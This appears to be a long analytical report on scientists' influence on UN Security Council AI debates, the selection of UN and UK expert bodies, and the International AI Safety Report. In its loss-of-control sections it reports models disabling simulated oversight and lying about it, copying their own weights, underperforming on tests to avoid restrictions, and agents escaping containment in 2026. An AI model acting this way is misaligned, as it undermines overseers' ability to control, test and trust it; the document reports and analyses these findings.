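In December 2024, nine of the fifteen Council members mentioned LeCun and Li by name, nearly always to thank them. None attributed a particular idea to either. No state asked for LeCun's universal open model or endorsed Li's research institute. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, called both speakers "brilliant minds" and credited them with the general point that AI can do great good and great harm, which every government in the room already accepted. Guyana urged the Council to consider the recommendations made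 at the meeting but did not specify which ones.

Ecuador's foreign minister expressed interest in an expert panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Neither LeCun nor Li had mentioned the idea that morning, and she introduced it with the words "as has been proposed".

The earlier records suggest where the idea of a scientific panel on AI came from. In July 2023, Guterres told the Council that some states wanted a new UN body for AI, and he listed the IPCC among the possible models. By December 2024, states had already agreed to create a scientific panel, and Guterres opened the meeting by urging them to hurry. The idea had therefore been circulating in the UN for at least seventeen months. Scientists may well have introduced it, but if so, they did it outside the Council chamber.

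The other proposals that states repeated that day also came from UN reports. Guyana and Sierra Leone both backed a global fund to help poorer countries use AI, which the High-Level Advisory Body had recommended three months earlier. The body's members had spent most of a year on a report that governments could read, quote and negotiate over. A briefer has only a few minutes and no text for states to negotiate over, which may explain why Guyana's ambassador repeated the advisory body's recommendations but not Li's.

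### Was the Council the right place?

Some governments doubted that the Council should discuss AI. In 2023 Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, said that the choice of the Security Council chamber was "not obvious to us". He argued that Britain's concept note gave no concrete reason to connect AI with international peace and security, and that specialists should first identify the threats, which he said was likely to take years. In support, he said the briefers had left the impression of a technology in its early stages, with far more unknowns than knowns.

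Both supporters and opponents of early action can quote a scientist who is honest about uncertainty. Clark had argued that governments should start testing these systems now because nobody understood them, while Polyanskiy took the same ignorance as a reason to wait.

Polyanskiy also told the Council that a chatbot he had consulted agreed with him, but its answer supported him less well than his other source did. According to that answer, AI could threaten peace through cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation, though it could also have positive effects.

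Russia, Brazil and Ghana all preferred another forum. Brazil warned against treating AI mainly as a security matter, since most of its effects would come from peaceful uses, and said the General Assembly was better suited to a long discussion. Ghana wanted all UN members involved in writing any principles. Brazil and Ghana both wanted international rules but objected to fifteen states drafting them. Russia also opposed any oversight body that would stand above national governments. Because Russia is a permanent member, its opposition gave Zeng's working group poor prospects, whatever the group's scientific merits.

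Russia's objection had hardened by December 2024. Its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that governments had outlined a set of UN arrangements for AI and that the Council was not part of them. Blinken argued at the same meeting that the Council had to help set, update and "eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Nine months later, under a new president, the United States rejected centralised international control of the technology. The election explains this shift, which was larger than any that a briefer's argument seems to have produced in a government's position.

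### What the Council adopted

The July 2023 and December 2024 meetings produced no resolution or agreed statement. The Council had been dealing with technology before the scientists arrived. In 2020 it adopted a resolution supporting the use of new technologies in peacekeeping, and it followed this with a presidential statement in May 2021. That same month, two years before the pause letter, China hosted an informal session on emerging technologies. In 2023 China told the Council that this session was the first time anyone had brought AI to the Council's attention.

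The main text of the period was the Swiss-drafted presidential statement on scientific advances. It came out of a meeting on 21 October 2024, which Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists among the Council's formal meetings on technology. A presidential statement needs the agreement of all fifteen members but is not binding like a resolution can be. This one concerns science in general, and it neither sets limits on AI nor creates a body to oversee it.

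Switzerland was also the member that had quoted Zeng fifteen months before, but this is weak evidence of the scientists' influence because the Swiss interest was older than his briefing. According to the UN Security Council record for July 2023, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates had proposed a UN group on digital technology to Guterres five years earlier, and Switzerland had already used AI for a debate during its own presidency of the Council. Switzerland may have been collecting support for something it already wanted.

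The statement may matter more for scientists' access to the Council than for AI policy, because a future president who wants to invite a scientist can point to a commitment that every member accepted. Sierra Leone recalled in December 2024 that it had joined Switzerland and Slovenia that October in calling on the Council to seek expert advice and work with research institutions. Japan said that the Council must now consider the effects of science systematically.

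Governments that wanted a text specifically about AI went to the General Assembly. In 2024 it adopted by consensus an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build their own capacity. South Korea and the Netherlands drafted another on military AI, which South Korea reported 165 states had supported. Council members cited these resolutions during much of the December 2024 meeting.

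Four Council members issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025. It represented only those four governments and did not need the agreement of the other eleven members. France then brought AI back to a formal meeting in September 2026.

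## Appointment records: how governments and the UN chose their experts

Three governments chose the six outside speakers at the Security Council's first three formal meetings on AI, and none was required to hold a competition. Britain had almost as much freedom when it appointed Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report. States then named their own advisers to the report, and the UN filled its two expert bodies through public calls that drew thousands of candidates.

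| Post | Who could propose | Who could block | Nationality and gender | Outside interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council briefer | Usually the presidency | Any member could force a vote, and an invitation then needs nine votes | No rule | No rule |
| Chair of the International AI Safety Report | The British government | Nobody had a formal right to | No published rule | Reports must be open about contributors' interests |
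| Expert Advisory Panel | Each invited state or organisation | Nobody had a formal right to | One nominee each, no gender rule | Britain asked states to avoid people with big commercial interests |
| High-Level Advisory Body | Anyone, including the candidate | The Secretary-General | Balance by region, gender and age | No rule in the public call |
| UN Scientific Panel | Any applicant, and states could nominate | The Secretary-General, then the General Assembly | At most two per nationality, with regional and gender balance | Full disclosure, at most two per employer, no UN staff |

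### Invitation by a Council presidency

The president of the Council reads out the briefers' names at the start of a meeting, and members usually accept them without a vote. Any member may object and ask for one. Sievers and Daws (2020) explain in *Rare rule 39 vote on inviting a briefer highlights question* that an invitation then needs nine of the fifteen votes. The five permanent members cannot veto it because the decision is procedural.

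Up to October 2020, the Council had voted down only three invitations under this rule. In 1981 it turned away a Namibian political party, and in 2018 a woman Russia wanted to speak about eastern Ukraine. In 2020 Russia, which then held the Council presidency, proposed that José Bustani, a former head of the international chemical weapons watchdog, speak at a meeting on Syria. Three members voted for him, six against, and six abstained. Russia's representative then read out Bustani's speech as part of his own statement.

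The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2024), which gives guidance on the Council's working methods, mentions the value of hearing "a variety of briefers". Its section on briefings sets no limits on briefers' nationality, gender or commercial interests, so LeCun's job at Meta was no obstacle to his invitation. But members did know about his position, since Antony Blinken gave his title when inviting him to speak.

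### Appointment by a host government

On 2 November 2023, the second day of the Bletchley summit, the countries present agreed to support a report on the state of AI science. The UK government announced the report in a statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), which says that Britain, "as host", had commissioned Bengio to chair it. The statement does not mention a competition or vote.

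Two of the people behind the summit explained the choice of Bengio to members of parliament six days later, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had represented the prime minister in the summit negotiations, called Bengio "arguably the godfather of AI" and compared the Turing Award to a Nobel Prize. More practically, he said that the next summit was only six months away, that Britain feared the UN's new advisory body would be too slow, and that Bengio "saw the urgency" and would commit to finishing in time.

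Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee that the government had got to know Bengio through his role on the advisory board of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a UK government unit that was learning to test the most advanced models. The unit's first progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*, lists Bengio first among the board's members.

Hinton and LeCun had shared Bengio's Turing Award, so the prize alone cannot explain the appointment. Britain wanted an eminent scientist who was willing to work fast, and it already knew Bengio. He had also signed both of that year's warnings, which probably helped with a government trying to put AI safety on the international agenda. Clifford was defending a summit he had helped to organise, so he had good reason to present the appointment as a success. His remark about urgency is better evidence than his praise because it fits the timetable the governments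 had just agreed.

One government's choice of chair mattered a good deal because the chair had the final say on the report's scope, writers and wording, under rules that Britain published three months later in its *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024).

### Nomination by states

Under the same rules, the government of each country at Bletchley could choose one person for the Expert Advisory Panel, which advises Bengio on the report. The UN also had a nominee, and later lists include the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Neither Britain nor Bengio had a stated power to refuse nominees, and the nominees could not overrule Bengio.

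Clifford told the committee that he expected experts from outside government, "largely academics", but governments mostly sent someone else. *International AI Safety Report*, the UK government's notice of the panel's members, lists nominees from 28 countries as of July 2025. At least 15 of them worked for ministries or public agencies, or advised ministers. The United States sent a lawyer from its Commerce Department. Only the nominees of Brazil, Chile, China and India were listed as professors or academics. South Korea's may have been a fifth, but the notice lists that nominee under the Nigerian nominee's job title, apparently because of a copying error.

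Some states also took little notice of Britain's request about commercial interests. Japan nominated Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony, and Mexico nominated the managing director of LobsterTel.

These choices make more sense given the panel's other task, promoting the report's findings at home. An official who sees ministers every week may do that better than a professor, and some of the officials were also scientists, such as Canada's nominee, Mona Nemer, who was its chief science adviser. Even so, Clifford had expected the panel to consist largely of academics, and at least half of its members came from government.

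Some people were also chosen for more than one body. Kitano and Yi Zeng, China's nominee, had both sat on the High-Level Advisory Body. India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran, later joined the UN Scientific Panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy on technology, was a member of the High-Level Advisory Body and the UN's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel, and he now coordinates the UN Scientific Panel's secretariat. Earlier posts may have helped these men get later ones, because an institution takes less of a risk with someone another institution has already chosen.

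### Open call and appointment

In 2023 anyone could nominate themselves or someone else for the High-Level Advisory Body. The United Nations' public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for leading expertise in any field relevant to governing AI and welcomed serving officials and company staff. The UN would judge nominees on their "suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute", and states did not vote on the list. The UN had planned for up to 32 members, but according to its *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 people from 33 countries, out of over 2,000 nominations.

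The General Assembly gave the Secretary-General less discretion when it created the UN Scientific Panel. Its resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), required an open call with published criteria, after which he would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation.

Negotiators clashed over how far governments should control the nominations. Tony Oweke, who took part for the developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted a larger role for governments and that richer states fiercely opposed it. The resolution asks for "due consideration" of states' nominees, so the Secretary-General must consider them but does not have to choose them.

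The call was open from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The post is unpaid. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office, which Gill runs. Guterres published his 40 names on 4 February 2026. The Assembly appointed them later that month by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against.

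The resolution also made candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and keep doing so if appointed. But disclosing an interest does not disqualify anyone, and four of the 40 have their main jobs at US technology companies:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral of France leads AI research and healthcare work at Google DeepMind.
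- Maximilian Nickel of Germany is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese of Italy is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a Stanford professor.

Governments had widely agreed that the panel should be independent of big technology companies, and Oweke doubts it can be with these four on it. The limit of two members per affiliation stops any one company from packing the panel, but does not limit how many members come from the industry as a whole.

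Ukraine abstained in the General Assembly over a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank and chairs Russia's AI ethics commission.

The panel's 40 members elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Governments had put Bengio on the panel, but his fellow experts chose him as co-chair, his most prominent UN post.

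### Who got the seats

The table counts members by UN regional group and by main post and field. The posts and fields are those listed in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) and its later list of the panel. The "Western Europe and others" group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Israel and Türkiye.

| | High-Level Advisory Body (39) | UN Scientific Panel (40) |
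|---|---|---|
| **Region** | | |
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 11 | 10 |
| Africa | 6 | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 3 |
| No country listed | 1 | 0 |
| **Employer** | | |
| Universities and public research bodies | 15 | 29 |
| Governments, parliaments and courts | 9 | 0 |
| Companies | 6 | 7 |
| Nonprofits and media | 4 | 2 |
| Other or not stated | 5 | 2 |
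| **Field** | | |
| Computing and AI | about 14 | 33 |
| Other fields | about 25 | 7 |
| **View on extinction risk** | | |
| Signed the May 2023 statement | at least 1 (Zeng) | at least 1 (Bengio) |

Some of these classifications are arguable. Leslie Teo of Singapore, for instance, counts under computing because he leads a large language model project, but he used to be an economist. The figures for the advisory body's fields are even rougher because the UN listed its members' jobs, not their subjects.

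Views on extinction risk are the hardest to count, because neither public call included a question about them and the UN's lists don't record them. A count would mean guessing the views of most of the 79 members. Jaan Tallinn, who served on the advisory body, co-founded a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. Ressa has campaigned for red lines, but a person may support those without expecting extinction.

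The policy advisory body and the scientific panel that succeeded it have no members in common. The UN replaced ministers and lawyers with computer scientists, as expected for a scientific panel, but no region gained or lost more than two seats. Four members of each body came from US technology companies. Those on the advisory body were from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Merit, representation or agreement

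Officially, the panel's members were chosen on merit, and that is partly true. The UN had about 65 applicants for each seat, so it could turn down people who were merely competent. Prizes and fame mattered much less. Of the nine scientists introduced at the start, only Bengio is on the panel and only Zeng was on the advisory body. Hinton, LeCun, Russell, Hassabis, Li, Choi and Yao were on neither.

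No nationality could hold more than two seats, and China's went to Song Haitao and Wang Jian. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud, the computing arm of the Chinese internet company, and now directs Zhejiang Lab. The United Nations credits Song with connecting technical innovation to "high-level policy-making and industrial transformation" but lists no employer for him. Yao and Zeng are both better known abroad. If international standing had decided the selection, at least one of them would probably have been chosen, provided he applied.

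Representation explains the tallies better. The two selections were a little over two years apart and involved different people from largely different professions, yet they produced nearly the same regional mix, probably not by coincidence. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, and 19 are women. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members.

But the UN counts members by nationality, not by where they work. Four of the eight African members hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. Eight panel members hold posts at American universities, although only two are listed as Americans. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the resolution allows. A West African government may therefore have a compatriot on the panel but no member who works under local conditions.

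The third possibility is that Guterres chose people who agreed with him. He wanted a larger UN role in AI before he picked the advisory body, and its members later recommended one. But people who volunteer to advise the UN are likely to think well of it already, so his selection may have had little effect on their recommendation.

These explanations are hard to test because nobody outside the process can compare the people chosen with the people turned down. Africans hold a fifth of the panel's seats, which would suggest a strong preference for African candidates if they were a twentieth of the applicants, but no preference if they were a fifth. The published figures do not show which is true, or whether Yao was rejected or never applied. The US delegate complained of "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, according to the Philippine Daily Inquirer. Washington also opposed the panel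 on other grounds, but this complaint was largely right, because the UN named the criteria and the reviewers without explaining how 2,600 names were narrowed to 40.

### Three presidencies and their briefers

Choices at the Security Council are easier to compare because three governments filled the same role within about two years. None of their concept notes gives a reason for choosing particular people, so the reasons have to be inferred from what each government was trying to do at the time.

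Britain wanted the meeting to build momentum for its own safety summit in autumn 2023. On 27 June, its deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, described the meeting's aims to PassBlue and said that two AI experts would speak (*The UK Is Angling for Global Oversight of AI Through the UN*, 2023). Britain had still not named the experts on 3 July, though it may already have had people in mind.

Both choices suited that policy. The British concept note had mentioned experts' warnings that future AI might "endanger humanity", and Zeng had signed one such warning. He also gave Britain a Chinese speaker four months before it hosted China at Bletchley. The UK government's press release that day, *Foreign Secretary to call for international cooperation to manage the global implications*, introduced him as co-director of a China-UK research centre without mentioning the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Clark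 wanted governments to test advanced models, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce that would do so.

The United States had different worries in December 2024. According to Security Council Report's summary of its concept note, it asked how states could reduce AI's risks while avoiding a "patchwork of global governance" that might hamper innovation and keep the technology from developing countries. LeCun's request for common rules that left open models alone closely matched these concerns, and Li's case for public investment fitted them nearly as well. Both worked at American institutions. But Blinken also wanted the Council to help enforce norms one day, which LeCun had not requested.

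South Korea's note, which its ambassador circulated in *Letter dated 19 September 2025 from the Permanent Representative* (Cha, 2025), was more evenly balanced between benefits and risks. It included a question about "the most urgent risks associated with the misuse" of AI but did not mention extinction. It also noted that South Korea had hosted the 2024 Seoul summit, for which Bengio's team had produced its interim report, so the government had good reason to know his work. According to The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*, Lee also used the debate to promote an AI initiative for Asia-Pacific economies. South Korea wanted both growth and safety, and it could invite Bengio without adopting all his views.

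LeCun and Bengio shared a prize for related work, so merit cannot explain why Washington invited LeCun and Seoul invited Bengio. Representation explains little more. Each country invited one man and one woman, but all four worked in North America, and none of the six briefers at the first three meetings worked in Africa, Latin America or Europe. Geography plainly counted only in Britain's choice of Zeng.

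That leaves agreement with the host's policy as the best of the three explanations, which Boswell's account would predict. It fits Britain and the United States well and South Korea more loosely. Practical reasons may also explain the choices. LeCun taught at New York University, a few miles from the Council chamber, while Bengio spoke by video from elsewhere. Either government may also have asked someone else first, since the concept notes name only the people who accepted.

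## Case history: the International AI Safety Report

As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio has had three years, a staff and hundreds of pages to set out the evidence on AI risk for governments. If his scientific standing has given him influence as well as access, the report is one of the most likely places to find it.

### From Bletchley to the second report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of what scientists knew about the most capable AI systems. In its rules of February 2024, the UK government scheduled one publication for the second quarter of that year and another for the fourth. Bengio's team met the first deadline and missed the second by about a month.

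| Edition | Date | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 17 May 2024 | Survey of capabilities, risks and technical safeguards by 75 experts |
| First full report | 29 January 2025 | Longer survey by 96 experts, with new material on open models and gaps in the evidence |
| First key update | October 2025 | New capabilities and their implications for biological, cyber and oversight risks |
| Second key update | 25 November 2025 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
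| Second full report | 3 February 2026 | Narrower survey by more than 100 experts, with forecasts and scenarios to 2030 |

The interim report came out days before the Seoul summit, and the two full reports came out shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi. The key updates were shorter and were not timed to a summit. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, explained that the field was moving too fast for one publication a year.

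The first full report was out of date by the time it was published. Its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024, and later that month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored well above any earlier system on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a chair's note about o3 to the edition that the UK government published in January. He admitted that he and many other experts had thought one of its results was out of reach, and he warned that AI had gained capabilities since his team assessed the risks.

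The second full report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), narrowed its subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers. The United States had nominated an adviser for each earlier edition but did not back this one. The report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to a summary of the same title by BISI, a London think tank.

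No further edition or update seems to have followed by early December 2026. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, so they could not consider the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment in July 2026.

### How a draft becomes a text

The British rules for the first report and the description in the second fit together into one procedure:

1. Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers. The writing team for the second report had more than 30 members.
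2. Outside specialists review early drafts.
3. The Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups comment on a combined draft.
4. The secretariat collects the panel's comments, and the writers decide which to accept.
5. Panel members see a near-final version. Anyone who still disagrees can have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.
6. Bengio settles whatever remains in dispute and takes final responsibility for the text.

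The secretariat is mostly British. For the 2026 edition, nine of its members came from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and five came from Mila, the institute Bengio founded.

Bengio named the IPCC as an inspiration in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website. But governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, whereas their nominees to Bengio's panel can only comment. This lets Bengio's team work faster and prevents any government from vetoing a sentence it dislikes. However, because no government has accepted any particular sentence, officials can ignore an inconvenient one without breaking an agreement.

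The interim report has a page headed "Differing views", but neither full report lists one in its contents. The reports mostly describe disagreement in the main text. Bengio (2024), *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, reports that some experts think a slowdown in AI progress is by far the most likely outcome, while others think extremely rapid progress is possible or likely. It traces much of the dispute about risk to different expectations of how fast AI will improve, how society will respond and how well those responses will work. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Fisher and Severini's, because time and better data could settle at least some of these questions.

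Bengio's team is not allowed to make policy recommendations, but the difference between a finding and a recommendation can be slight. In the second report, the writers concluded that several safeguards together manage risk more robustly than one. *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), presented this as advice to layer "multiple approaches". The writers had not told governments to require anything, though a minister could easily read their conclusion that way.

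### The evidence dilemma

The report's main contribution to the vocabulary of AI policy is the "evidence dilemma", which the January 2025 edition lists among its key findings. AI systems can improve within months, but evidence of the harm they do takes longer to collect. A government that acts early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, while one that waits for stronger evidence may be unprepared or too late to reduce the risk.

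In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects, and has become difficult to control by the time they understand them. Bengio's team applied this idea to AI, which changes unusually fast.

The evidence dilemma also answers Russia's position in the Security Council in 2023 that specialists should first spend years identifying the threats, because waiting may have drawbacks. Acting early has drawbacks too, and the International AI Safety Report 2026 describes these more strongly than before, warning that early measures could be harmful and could become entrenched.

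A government can recognise the dilemma and still not know what to do. Suppose a rule would cost 1 unit and would certainly prevent a harm costing 100. On expected cost alone, the rule is worth having if the chance of harm is above 1 per cent. Some experts would put the chance of loss of control far above that, and others far below. The report describes the likelihood as uncertain and does not give a number, so two ministers could accept everything in it and still reach opposite decisions.

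One way to reduce the dilemma is to decide in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. A developer might promise to add safeguards once a model scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. Another way is to require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it.

Both depend on reliable tests, and Bengio and colleagues found that testing had become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use. In some experiments, they scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. A government that waits for a test result before carrying out its plan could therefore act too late.

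The UN Scientific Panel made a similar argument in July 2026, warning that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel and may well have brought the idea to it. But the press release that Xinhua quotes did not use the phrase "evidence dilemma", and the 39 other members could have read the same literature, so the resemblance is only suggestive evidence that he influenced the panel's wording.

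### Loss of control: the chair and the report

Bengio's team defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, an AI system would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gave it the opportunity.

By late 2025 researchers had found early signs, mostly in laboratories, of the capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied to new servers what it had been told were its own code and weights. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of long tasks. The length of task that agents could manage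 had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The International AI Safety Report concluded that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

Bengio spoke very differently in September 2026, in his Security Council speech and at a meeting at UN headquarters during the same General Assembly. *The Manila Times* covered the meeting in *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026).

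| Question | Bengio's team, February 2026 | Bengio in his own name, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How close is the danger? | Current systems pose no immediate risk of loss of control | The dangers of advanced AI are "real and imminent" |
| How likely is it? | Experts disagree, and some find it implausible | If capabilities grow and nobody solves alignment, AI will "almost certain[ly]" get through human defences |
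| What is the evidence? | Mainly early signs in laboratory tests | Companies' agents escaped containment and launched cyberattacks |
| What should governments do? | No recommendation | License advanced AI, require liability insurance and make developers prove safety before training and release |

The table somewhat overstates the contrast. The dangers Bengio called "imminent" included misuse and concentrated power as well as loss of control, and he told the Council that the future was "uncertain and debated". The July incidents, which happened between the two texts, also gave anyone good reason to become more worried.

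In the January 2025 report, Bengio's team wrote that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The next month, Bengio and 12 colleagues released a paper titled *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. No dramatic incident explains the difference. Bengio had to present the whole debate as the report's chair, but he could take a side in his own research.

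His colleagues may have restrained him too. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, was a senior adviser to all three main editions. Sayash Kapoor, his co-author and a fellow sceptic, was in the writing group for both full reports. Hinton, Russell and Yao were also senior advisers to the full reports. LeCun was not, although Meta, his employer at the time, reviewed both.

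The office restrained Bengio's claims, but it also gave his concerns more prominence. Loss of control took up about 10 of the 96 pages on risks in the first full report and 8 of 52 in the second, a rise from roughly a tenth to a seventh. Its share rose because the writers removed other subjects, not because the section grew. Bengio says they did this after extensive consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work.

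The choice of references also favours his side of the argument. The 2026 report cites six works for the view that human extinction is plausible, starting with an article in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others. It cites four for the opposing view. Judging by their titles, two of those four study sceptics' arguments rather than make the sceptical case, and a lead writer of the report co-wrote one of the two. The references therefore include few scientists of similar standing who argue the opposing view.

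The report also includes Bengio's own research among the possible remedies. It describes AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals, which could help oversee less trustworthy systems, and cites the February 2025 paper. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, was founded to develop this kind of AI. The report lists his post there, and the idea is only one of many it covers. Still, Bengio could put his own proposal before 29 governments' advisers in a document whose final wording he controlled, which few researchers can do.

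Bengio could not use the report to tell governments that catastrophe was likely, but he could make sure they read about the possibility in a text their own nominees had reviewed. This gave him more influence than access alone, because officials who might have dismissed an open letter now had the claim about extinction risk in an official assessment. That does not establish whether the report changed their policies.

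### What governments did with it

Summit hosts used the report most visibly. Ministers from South Korea, France and India each wrote or co-wrote a foreword to the edition published before their country's summit. In *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*, the UK government said the interim report would inform the discussions in Seoul. The UK's AI minister wrote in the 2026 edition that India would showcase the report in New Delhi.

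The forewords show how easily ministers could fit the report to policies they already had. The French and British ministers argued that safety would build the trust people need to adopt AI. India's minister linked safety to inclusion and fair access to data and computing power. He also picked out testing, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments by developers. He or his officials had therefore engaged with the contents, though a foreword does not commit a government to anything.

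Governments also distributed the report. Britain published translations of the 2025 summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the UN's official languages other than English. Australia's industry department has its own pages for the second full report and the second key update, and it revised both pages on 1 June 2026. Australia had a nominee on the panel, so its promotion of the report is weaker evidence of the report's reputation than an endorsement from a government with no nominee would be.

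None of this shows that a government changed a decision because of the report. Showing that would take evidence such as a regulator's record that a finding in the report had altered a testing threshold. The 2026 International AI Safety Report notes that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions were turning such practices into legal requirements, but it does not claim credit for either.

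Diplomacy's effect on the report is better documented than the report's effect on diplomacy. Bengio's team changed the report's scope partly because the UN had created another panel, and said so in print. The team also depends on governments' interest for its summit platform, nominees and secretariat.

### Criticisms and replies

Some critics object that the report covers AI's risks but contains little about its benefits. A minister who reads only about dangers may overestimate the case for regulation. The International AI Safety Report acknowledged in 2025 that the benefits were vast but outside its scope, and that sound policy must weigh them against the risks. This defence is fair for a safety assessment, but weaker for a summit's main scientific document. After Bengio's team also dropped bias and privacy, governments worried about those harms had less reason to use the report.

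In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the first full report, Roel Dobbe made a different complaint about scope, objecting that the writers concentrated on technical ways to reduce risk. Dobbe works in system safety, which treats accidents as failures of whole organisations as well as of machines. Dobbe did credit the writers with noticing competitive pressure and the information that companies keep from governments.

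The next edition partly addressed this criticism. The writers renamed the chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" to "Risk management", and included sections on institutional challenges and on society's ability to absorb shocks. They also listed Dobbe as an informal reviewer. Dobbe may have prompted these changes or been one of many people who wanted them, but the evidence connecting a published argument to a revised text is clearer here than anywhere in the Security Council's records.

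The evidence is a harder problem, because much of what is known about the most advanced models comes from the companies that sell them. Bengio's team puts an asterisk on any reference if an AI company published it or most of its authors work for one. Of the 64 references that first appear in the section on loss of control, only five have an asterisk, but the section also relies on company documents introduced earlier. It has five sources for the claim that leading models can reliably show awareness of their situation, and two of them are Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on their own models. The labelling is also incomplete. A study of automated researchers that subtly underperform has no asterisk, although Anthropic published it on its own website.

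The writers reply that they state the limits of the evidence. They describe the worrying behaviour as rudimentary, confined to particular experiments and usually easy to detect. They also cite a paper that compares research on AI "scheming" with attempts to teach apes language. This is a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, but the report still depends on companies for evidence. Leaving that evidence out would make matters worse, because outsiders often cannot run the same tests. Governments could reduce this dependence by giving independent researchers more access to the models.

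The report is closely tied to the UK government. Britain commissioned it, owns the copyright and published it in a government department's numbered research series. The AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* lists the interim edition alongside the institute's own software and its new office in San Francisco. The institute also produced some of the report's evidence, including the tests of whether models can copy themselves. When Bengio described the interim report on his website, he used nearly the same words as the British press release, presenting it as a study of what AI could do if governments failed to deepen their collaboration. Deeper collaboration was British policy, so his description was hardly a neutral summary of the science.

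The UK government said in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the page accompanying the first full report, that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the report's content. It described its own role as operational support and said it would provide the secretariat only until countries agreed on a long-term international home. Bengio has said it was important to him that Britain promised the writers complete independence.

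The claim of no influence is too strong if it covers comments, since government nominees and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed the draft and the writers accepted some of their comments. The claim is more plausible if it means that nobody outside the team could dictate a sentence. There is no sign that Britain tried to, although it was still providing most of the secretariat two years after the first edition. Publishing the drafts with the reviewers' comments would let outsiders check the claim and help show how much of the text came from Bengio.

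## Case history: from UN advisory body to UN Scientific Panel

Britain could launch the International AI Safety Report within months because it needed support only from the governments at Bletchley, while the UN Scientific Panel needed the General Assembly's support and took almost three years. The longer process produced more dated documents, which make it easier to trace who proposed the panel and who altered it.

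### An idea older than the warnings

In December 2018 France and Canada announced an International Panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States resisted, and in 2020 a group of governments launched the looser Global Partnership on AI. That year António Guterres wrote in his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* that he intended to set up an advisory body on AI.

He therefore had this plan three years before the extinction statement of May 2023, although he presented his proposals that June as an answer to the scientists. The early date suggests that the statement did not give him the idea, but it may have affected the timing. He had not acted on the plan since 2020, then carried it out within five months of the statement, though ChatGPT had also come out in the meantime.

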